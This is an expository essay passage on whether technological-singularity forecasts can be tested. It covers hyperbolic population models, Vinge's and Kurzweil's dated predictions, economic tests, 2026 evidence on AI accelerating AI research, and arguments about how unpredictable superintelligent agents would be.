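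The paper gives less support to Rocha's other point, about the failure of fixed rules. The authors wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with the need for food for at least three more generations. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". The tone is playful, but the food forecast was serious and has done fairly well so far. DeGeurin credits them with correctly expecting that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed.

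If we read the forecast of infinity as conditional on growth continuing as before, it was not refuted, because growth did not continue that way. But this defence works for any formula and leaves very little to test. The remaining unconditional forecast is that growth would stop following the formula before the end of 2026. This was correct, but it could hardly have been wrong, so the authors deserve little credit for it.

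### A curve that turns away from infinity

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, revisited the problem using population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line. The line from about 1800 to 2000 would reach zero in 2030 if extended, close to the date predicted in 1960.

But Yakovenko found that the hyperbola fits only the period after about 1700. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, and the population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Growth then sped up gradually, and the curve that fits everything before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the faster growth after 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, Elizabeth I, using a formula of this kind and good data up to her own time, would have been wrong about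 the date by more than 1,000 years, rather than by at most 110.

Since 2000 the real values of 1/N have risen above the straight line. Yakovenko models this with a method from quantum physics called avoided crossing, in which two lines that seem about to meet bend away from each other. In place of 1/N = (t_s − t)/C he writes

1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ₀²)/C,

where τ₀ is a new constant, measured in years. Far from t_s, the new constant makes almost no difference and the curve is the old hyperbola. At t_s the square root equals τ₀ and not zero, so the population reaches a maximum of C/τ₀ and then declines. The best fit has τ₀ = 32 years and C = 2.63 × 10¹¹, which gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030.

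His reason for the bend is that the time the population needs to grow by a fixed factor, which shrinks towards zero on a hyperbola, seems unlikely to become much shorter than a human life. In his new formula, the corresponding time (one divided by the growth rate) never falls below 2τ₀, or 64 years.

The fit is good up to 2023, but the peak already looks too early and too low. The United Nations' median projection, which Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) use in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, gives 8.23 billion people in 2025 and 9.66 billion in 2050. So by the UN's count, the population reached Yakovenko's predicted maximum five years early and was still growing. Yakovenko warns that he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but the difference can't matter for long when the population is growing by about 70 million a year.

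As in 1993, the growth rates differ more than the totals. Yakovenko's simpler formula above implies growth of about 0.5 per cent in 2025, while Zaccone and colleagues' fit to the UN projection gives almost 0.9 per cent.

The decline after the peak is even harder to believe. Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical around 2030, so it falls to 5.82 billion in 2062, the same as its value for 1998 and a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years. About 60 million people now die each year. Even if that rose to an average of 80 million, total deaths over the period would be about 2.6 billion, so births would have to average only about 5 million a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. Short of a catastrophe, the population can't fall that fast. The symmetry comes from the square root in the formula, and data from before the peak can't confirm it.

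Demographers also expect a peak, but later. The UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, they estimate that the average number of children per woman may fall in 2026 below the replacement level, at which each generation just replaces itself. The population would still grow for another thirty years, because today's large young generations have yet to have children and grow old. Yakovenko's formula doesn't include people's ages, so it can't represent this delay.

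He accepts that the decline may come a decade or two later than 2030, a delay he calls tiny on the scale of human history. That is a fair defence of the broad claim that hyperbolic growth has ended. But anyone planning schools or pensions for 2050 needs to know whether there will be fewer than 7 billion people or nearly 10 billion.

### Later dates for infinity

Johansen and Sornette looked for the same pattern in both economic and population data. They studied world output over two thousand years and several stock market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that the Foundation for the Study of Cycles had extended back to 1790. They concluded that both population and the economy were heading for a singularity in 2052 ± 10 years.

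The date depends heavily on the formula. A simple power law fitted to the population figures gave 2078. Curves with the date fixed in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all followed the data reasonably well, because a steeper curve can offset a later date. To narrow the range, the researchers added waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches. The best fit then gave 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. They repeated the exercise on eight versions of the data, most of them with points removed from one end or the other. All but the version ending in 1970 gave similar results, and those seven are the source of the 2052 ± 10 estimate.

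The range of 2042 to 2062 does not overlap with the 1960 paper's range of 2021 to 2032, although both came from much the same history. Like the earlier margin, the ± 10 years leaves out the uncertainty about which formula to use. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also warn that when the data lie far from the singularity, the errors in the fitted constants are bound to be large, even if the curve appears to follow the data accurately.

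Johansen and Sornette calculated that the Dow Jones, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. It passed 36,000 in late 2021, only slightly later than they forecast. But steady growth of between 5 and 6 per cent a year from 2000 would have taken the index to the same level at the same time, so the forecast's success is not evidence that the index was on a path to infinity.

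They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity because friction and finite size prevent it. A coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles, and in the ideal equations its speed becomes infinite, but air and the table stop it first. On this view, the slowdown is a sign that the transition has begun. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because either faster or slower growth would count as support for the singularity. To make it testable, they would have had to say in advance how early the slowdown could begin and what the new regime would look like.

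In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model includes random shocks, so it assigns probabilities to a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. This is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but Kurzweil relies mainly on exponential curves, which never reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the economy may be less stable than steady recent growth suggests, and he showed that a model of this kind can produce a collapse as well as an explosion if production uses up natural resources.

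Output could behave differently from population. The feedback behind hyperbolic population growth ended when people stopped turning extra wealth into larger families. If machines could do the work of inventors, an economy could turn extra wealth into more machines, and the feedback might start again. A curve fitted to the distant past can't show whether this has happened, but economists have tried to test for it directly in current growth.

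### A deadline for the formula

If a growth curve reaches infinity on a certain date, the forecast is that its formula must stop describing the world by then, since neither people nor goods can be infinite in number. That is only the latest possible date, and other knowledge can establish an earlier one.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, could have given a much earlier date for its formula's failure. By 2007 the formula required growth of 5 per cent a year. Even countries with very high birth rates have had only about 50 births a year for every thousand people, which would give 5 per cent growth if nobody died. So biology alone implied that the formula would fail about 20 years before it reached infinity. Lack of space, the danger the paper stressed, would have come last, because the formula reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours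 before the infinite value.

Knowing that a formula must fail by a certain date does not tell us what will replace it. The physicist Sergei Kapitza modified the hyperbola differently from Yakovenko, by limiting the number of people added each year. His curve is much the same in the distant past, but after the singular date the population keeps rising slowly and levels off at twice its value on that date. Yakovenko shows that this curve fits the recent figures badly, which he could do only because the slowdown had already begun. In 1960, a peak, a plateau, a collapse and a change to slower growth were all consistent with the 24 estimates.

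To choose between such outcomes, a forecaster needs information that the formula leaves out. For population, that means the ages of people now alive and the number of children they are having. Demographers had this information both before and after 13 November 2026, and their projections for 2050 did not become less reliable when the date passed, because the infinity in the formula did not limit forecasts made by other methods.

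## Can the technological singularity be tested as a forecast?

Von Foerster and his coauthors forecast one quantity and one date, so everyone could see that they were wrong. Forecasts of the technological singularity usually include a date too, but they combine several claims that need different evidence and different judges.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who could judge |
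|---|---|---|---|
| Machines exceed human intelligence by a certain date. | They beat the best people at everything on a list drawn up beforehand, including long pieces of real work. | The date passes and people are still better at some of the tasks. | A panel that both sides choose in advance |
| Machines speed up their own improvement. | Progress gets faster as machines do more of the research, and extra money, staff and computing power don't explain it. | Machines do most of the research and progress is no faster, or it speeds up once and then slows again. | Outside researchers who can see AI companies' internal records |
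| Growth accelerates. | Output per person grows faster for many years than in any past boom. | Growth stays within its historical range long after machines have taken over research. | National statistical agencies |
| Understanding then fails. | Forecasts made before the transition lose more skill than forecasts lost in earlier upheavals. | They keep about as much skill as those earlier forecasts did. | Whoever settles the questions, if they still exist |

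As with the three ideas that Bostrom separated, confirming one of these claims doesn't confirm the next.

### Vinge's deadline

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the main text, he forecast that they would actually create it in that time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

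The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 could pass many professional exams, but hardly anyone thought it was more intelligent than people overall, so the forecast in the main text was wrong. The version in the abstract is harder to refute, because someone could argue that the chips of 2023 were powerful enough and only the right software was missing.

Vinge's dated forecast is still open. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he was right that it would not happen before 2005. If "surprised" means a chance of one in ten, he gave a 90 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2030. His Brier score will be 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't.

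The result of any test will depend on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge allowed for four routes to it: computers, networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If test scores were the criterion, his forecast would have been true when he made it. A judge today who went by the hardest mathematics might say that machines already qualify, but under Good's definition they would have to be better than humans at every intellectual activity.

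Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but experts disagreed about how much hardware a mind needs. He describes a 1992 workshop where one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years and a factor of ten billion takes about 66. The trend could therefore have supported any date from about 2012 to 2058, a range nearly twice as wide as the one Vinge chose.

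### Signs that it is coming, and signs that it isn't

Vinge also listed symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approaches. Automation would replace higher and higher level jobs, and real technological unemployment would finally arrive. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to catch on. By 1993 the delay seemed to be about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. Artists in other fields would face the same difficulty as science fiction writers. He had already heard comic book writers worry about creating spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

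Some of this has happened, but a symptom is strong evidence for a singularity only if it would be unlikely without one. Suppose automation of skilled work is 90 per cent likely if a singularity is coming and 60 per cent likely if it isn't. Seeing that automation then multiplies the odds of a singularity by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

Vinge was unusual in also describing what people would see if he was wrong. In that case, he suggested in 1993, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. There would be some very powerful machines, but they would never "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but the cause was heat. Manufacturers went on adding transistors and used them to run more calculations side by side, which suited neural networks very well.

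Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described this failure in more detail and called it the "Age of Failed Dreams". In his scenario, it begins when software projects that try to exploit better hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for advanced chips falls because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends without reaching a physical limit. Data storage is among the last things to stagnate. In 2040, elderly technology enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

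So far, the opposite has happened. Demand for advanced chips has soared, and human engineers no longer write all software themselves. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of short studies by a group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. This is good evidence against the failure Vinge described, but weaker evidence for a singularity, since useful programming tools could appear even if progress later stalls for some other reason.

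In the same talk, Vinge called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. This forecast is conditional on there being no catastrophe, so nobody can score it if one happens. "Most likely" also doesn't have to mean a probability above 50 per cent, since 30 per cent could be enough if there are four possible outcomes.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil has forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. In the Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and people and try to tell which is which.

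In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each put up 10,000 dollars, and the winnings will go to charity. The bet is much more exact than most forecasts about AI. Three judges each talk to the machine and to three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem.

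These details matter because an easier test could already have settled the question. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. Two hours with a determined judge is a much harder test. Even a machine that passes it shows only that it can imitate a person, and it may have to hide what it does better than people. So the bet tests whether machines can match human conversation, which is a smaller claim than Vinge's.

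The forecast for 2045 also looks exact. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected 1,000 dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045, and people to spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, which gives a total of 10³⁵ calculations per second. He estimated 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one human brain, or 10²⁶ for ten billion brains, so the ratio of machine to human computation is 10⁹.

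Kurzweil's forecast uses a quantity that is easy to measure, the number of calculations, but it doesn't test the assumption that this quantity is linked to intelligence. Hardware sales figures could confirm the forecast even if programs were no more intelligent than today's, or refute it even if machines far surpassed people, because better programs might need less hardware.

### Twenty years away

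Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away when he published his book in 2005. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, found that gaps of this length are common. Of the 257 statements about the future of AI in their collection, 95 gave dates for human-level machines, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They found little support for the popular idea that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes.

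About twenty years is a convenient distance for a forecaster, because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that most of them will have forgotten the forecast by then. Forecasts that cluster there aren't necessarily wrong. If many people in 2005 had said "about twenty years", they would have meant the 2020s, when AI did become very capable. But predictions of "about twenty years" made in 1965, 1985 and 2005 can't all have rested on good evidence about the date.

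Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many writers repeated this. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, found that the result came from a spreadsheet error. The data didn't record who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that described how each person arrived at the prediction. They agreed that this was a mistake. Their general advice, that forecasters should be much less sure of their dates, doesn't depend on the faulty result. People who predict human-level AI have had almost no chance to learn from their results, because until recently the only feedback was that it hadn't happened yet.

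### Looking for it in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for a singularity that doesn't require defining intelligence. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he uses national statistics to examine whether computers are making economic growth accelerate without limit.

The main question is how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially human labour. If α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines and software, output grows at roughly

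α g_K + (1 − α) g_L

plus whatever comes from general technical progress, where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of capital and labour. Suppose that capital grows by 8 per cent a year and labour by 1 per cent. Output then grows by about 3.5 per cent when α is 0.35, and by about 5.9 per cent when α is 0.7.

If machines replace labour easily, α rises as they become cheaper and more plentiful, and growth shifts towards the faster rate. If they replace it poorly, labour remains scarce, α falls, and cheap computing makes less and less difference to growth. A similar test applies to what consumers buy. If they treat information goods, which improve fastest, as good substitutes for everything else, they spend a growing share of their income on them. If they don't, spending shifts towards services such as haircuts and hospital care, where productivity grows slowly, as information goods get cheaper.

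Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Productivity growth was not speeding up, and there was no general shift in spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. The main signs in favour were that capital's share of income was rising and that information technology made up a growing share of all capital. But on past trends, these shares would take about a century to reach the levels that a singularity requires. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

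Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015, so it predates the AI systems in use today. Anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures, and the people who collect the data have no stake in the result. But the tests would detect a change late. A machine that proves a famous theorem adds almost nothing to measured output, and a company that uses AI to build better AI may change its own research long before it changes the economy. His extrapolation also assumes that the trends continue at their old pace, which a feedback loop would change.

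### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

Evidence about the feedback loop itself has to come from AI companies, and in late 2026 two of them released some. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the "pretraining loss" of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i, then the loss over n tokens is

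L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is therefore also a score for forecasts, though the forecasts are about text.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures, which measure how well the models predict the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year at the old rate, compared with about 17 per cent a year at the new one.

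This would be strong evidence for self-acceleration if AI had caused it, but OpenAI may have been catching up, with people doing most of the work. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The slow progress before then also supports this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

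The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. The total improvement averages about 0.047 a year over four years, roughly twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. If AI is driving the improvement, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster. A few more models should show which explanation is right. However, Mowshowitz reports that the sample of code used for the measure is small, that the models divide text into tokens in different ways, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

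Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply, and stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss doesn't depend on this second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. So models became much more capable during years when the loss barely changed, and a steep fall in the loss doesn't mean that ability is growing seven times faster.

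The record also bears on the fourth claim. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If that is right, researchers could have extrapolated the loss curve perfectly without knowing what the models would be able to do.

### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR thought AI had probably caused most of the increase.

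Outsiders can't check the second part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public case rests mainly on an internal index of capability, and Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump followed by steady progress. As with Hutter's chess program, changing the index's scale could also make steady improvement look like acceleration, or hide real acceleration.

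A doubling may sound like the start of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't have to be one. Suppose that each improvement leads, through better AI researchers, to k further improvements of the same size. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. When k is one half, the total is 2, so the feedback doubles progress and then adds nothing more. In this simple model, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of k between about 0.23 and 0.67, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. The strong intelligence explosion claim needs k to be more than 1. These figures may be too low, because the later rounds of improvement take time and k could rise as the machines get better.

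In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI's effect on researchers must already be very large. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and only the methods benefit directly from better research. If computing power grows at rate c and efficiency at rate m, their product grows at rate m + c. To double that rate while c stays the same, m must rise to 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times its old value. Cotra puts this factor at 2 to 3.

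Research also needs computing power for experiments. If output is proportional to the square root of both labour and experiments, then doubling or tripling output with the same computing power requires about 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. This is close to the informal estimate of 12 from Anthropic's staff. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A strength of this forecast, from November 2026, is that people will soon be able to check it.

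The tenfold figure deserves less confidence than the doubling, because Cotra worked backwards from the doubling through several assumptions, and she calls the result very uncertain. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in merged code plausibly means coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. This minimum is consistent with a tenfold gain but doesn't establish one.

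If people still have to do a fraction s of a job at their old speed, the whole job can't go more than 1/s times faster, however fast the machines are. A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible only if people do at most a tenth of the job at their old speed. In early 2026, people still had a lot of checking to do. METR reported in March that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Anthropic's staff now use newer models, including unreleased ones, so the proportion may be lower for them.

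A result like this can't refute self-acceleration, because it measures a level of ability at one moment and acceleration is a change in speed. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, examines speed using four measures of progress. It finds that three of them sped up around the time companies began to train "reasoning" models. The fourth, based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, improved at a steady rate. People had introduced a new method and progress sped up where they applied it, so an acceleration can be real without machines helping to improve AI.

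Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives perhaps the fairest reading of METR's findings. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had thought. They strengthen the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson is now more confident that an intelligence explosion will happen, but says the evidence "could still go either way".

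People also disagree about who should decide when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI has plausibly caused progress to run at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it might be about to meet this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The company and its reviewers disagreed despite having a written criterion and much of the same data.

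### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that rapid growth over a year or two falls far short of what the hypothesis claims, which is that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model by Bostrom, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim starts with a low probability and needs very strong evidence, and that showing it to be physically possible is not enough.

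Thorstad's best empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and money, while the productivity of its research fell by a factor of eighteen. If AI research goes the same way, each improvement will take more labour and money than the last. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow progress.

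The obvious reply is that, in an intelligence explosion, the supply of researchers grows as well. The example of Moore's law can show how much this matters. Let A be the number of transistors on a chip and R the amount of research, and suppose that A grows at a rate proportional to

R/A^β,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, A doubled about 21 times, which is an increase of roughly three million. R had to rise eighteenfold to keep the growth rate constant, so A^β must also have risen eighteenfold, and β comes to about 0.2. If research had instead grown in proportion to A, the growth rate would have been proportional to A^0.8. It would have kept rising with A, and the curve would have reached infinity at a finite date.

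So ideas can get harder to find at the rate in Thorstad's example without preventing an explosion. He seems to accept this distinction, since a footnote of his says that diminishing productivity isn't a claim about how much research machines will supply. But this reply holds only if better machines supply proportionally more research. If research grew only with the logarithm of A, the growth rate would eventually fall. The value of β could also be much higher for AI than for chips. The Anthropic figures bear on these quantities and have shifted the evidence against Thorstad, though they fall short of the several orders of magnitude he has in mind.

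Thorstad's argument also does little to weaken Vinge's forecast, which required machines to surpass people by 2030. They could do that through steady progress. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

### Is it a matter of faith?

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello (2012) argue in *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* that people believe in the singularity on faith. Fideism is the view that one may believe something this way, without support from reason or evidence. They compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are weighty, unseen and distant in time. Belief in such things could still be rational if a sound argument or observations supported it, but they find neither for the singularity. They conclude that believers have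 no good reason to expect the singularity, not that it won't happen.

A forecast can be well founded even when the event is decades away. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and records of a comet's earlier visits to predict that it would return in about 1758. He died in 1742, and the comet appeared on time. In 2012 believers in an intelligence explosion had no comparable evidence, because nobody had measured the feedback that Good described, so the charge was fair then against anyone who was certain.

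The charge that belief in the singularity is a matter of faith is much less fair now. METR could have found that AI had no effect on the pace of research at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected an increase of only 15 to 30 per cent for the year, according to Mowshowitz. A belief that such measurements can support or weaken isn't faith, even if the measurements are poor and partly secret. A particular person may still hold it on faith, and one can find out by asking what would change their mind. Vinge answered that question in 1993 and at greater length in 2007. Somebody who postpones the date by twenty years whenever it passes, without becoming less confident, hasn't answered it.

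The charge that the singularity cannot be tested is strongest against the claim that human understanding fails after the transition. None of the measurements from 2026 tests this claim, and its supporters mostly rely on the argument that nobody can predict what a mind greater than their own will do.

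## Does greater intelligence make its possessor unpredictable?

The main argument that foresight is limited once machines become smarter than people is that anyone who could predict every decision of a smarter agent would be as smart as that agent. (An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a company or some programs.) Unlike the comparison with black holes, this argument gives a reason why the limit should come at that point.

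Vinge ran into the problem early in his career, when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell began his rejection letter, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI theory, quotes Vinge's account. An author has to supply a superhuman character's actual words and plans, which would take superhuman ability. A forecaster often needs much less, such as the probability that a plan will succeed.

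### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
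2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if step 1 covers every decision, since many amateurs can predict a chess champion's obvious moves. The contradiction rules out only a person who predicts every decision correctly. Someone could predict 99 out of 100 correctly without contradicting the proof, although the one they missed might be the most important.

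Step 2 ignores how long the prediction takes. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could work through the calculations of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search, so the prediction would be correct but too late to be useful.

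Step 3 assumes that the person predicts the machine's decisions by working them out. A spy who had stolen the machine's plans could predict every decision without being able to work any of them out. Someone with a second copy of the machine could run it to see what it decides, which is why Arbital limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". Arbital also exempts domains simple enough for perfect play. No machine can surpass a careful person at noughts and crosses, because the person knows how to avoid losing.

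The argument applies equally well to any two unequal minds, such as a chess champion and a beginner. Beginners have always lived among people whose exact decisions they couldn't foresee, but they could ask a human expert what was coming. They will lose that option if machines surpass everyone.

Yampolskiy also cites general limits on predicting what programs do. By Rice's theorem, for example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever produce a given output. This holds however intelligent the program is, and it doesn't stop anyone from proving facts about a particular program. More encouragingly, he reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied simple programs whose detailed behaviour nobody can work out faster than by running them, and found that the large-scale behaviour of some follows simpler rules that leave out the details.

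Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict a superintelligence better than chance. His proof leaves open what we can know about results, averages and constraints.

### Forecasting a chess game

A player who can't name the champion's next move can still forecast the result. Chess federations rate players with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

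E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A gap of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives about 0.99.

The moves are far harder to forecast. Suppose a weak player guesses the champion's move correctly 40 per cent of the time, and the champion makes 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing them all is 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in 10¹⁶.

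The result of a game becomes easier to predict as the gap in ability between the players grows. If we ignore draws and the stronger player wins with probability E, a forecaster who reports E should expect a Brier score of E(1 − E). This is 0.25 when the players are equal, 0.08 when the gap is 400 Elo points and 0.01 when it is 800.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov plays better than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief affects only his forecast of who will win. This casts doubt on Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that our surprise at an agent's actions is proportional to the gap in intelligence between us and the agent. Beyond some point, a wider gap may hardly affect how well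 we can guess the actions.

The forecast of the result depends on knowing the players' Elo ratings, which come from past games, and on knowing that the rules of chess don't change during play and that both players normally want to win. A forecaster who learned that the champion had taken a bribe to lose would have to reverse the forecast. The champion's skill would then make defeat more certain, because a strong player can reliably lose on purpose.

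### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for when someone can't predict a more capable agent's exact actions but can still predict their results. His example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't say which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and can drive, not where they started.

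Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to explain how this differs from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you write down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. In any position, you have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

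If Deep Blue plays a move you thought improbable, you should expect to lose sooner, because the move is probably better than you realized. The same move from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner, because it was chosen at random and is probably bad.

Someone with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end, and probabilities for the moves would then determine the probability of each result. A real observer can't do this calculation but has separate evidence about the result, since Deep Blue chooses moves because its calculations favour them.

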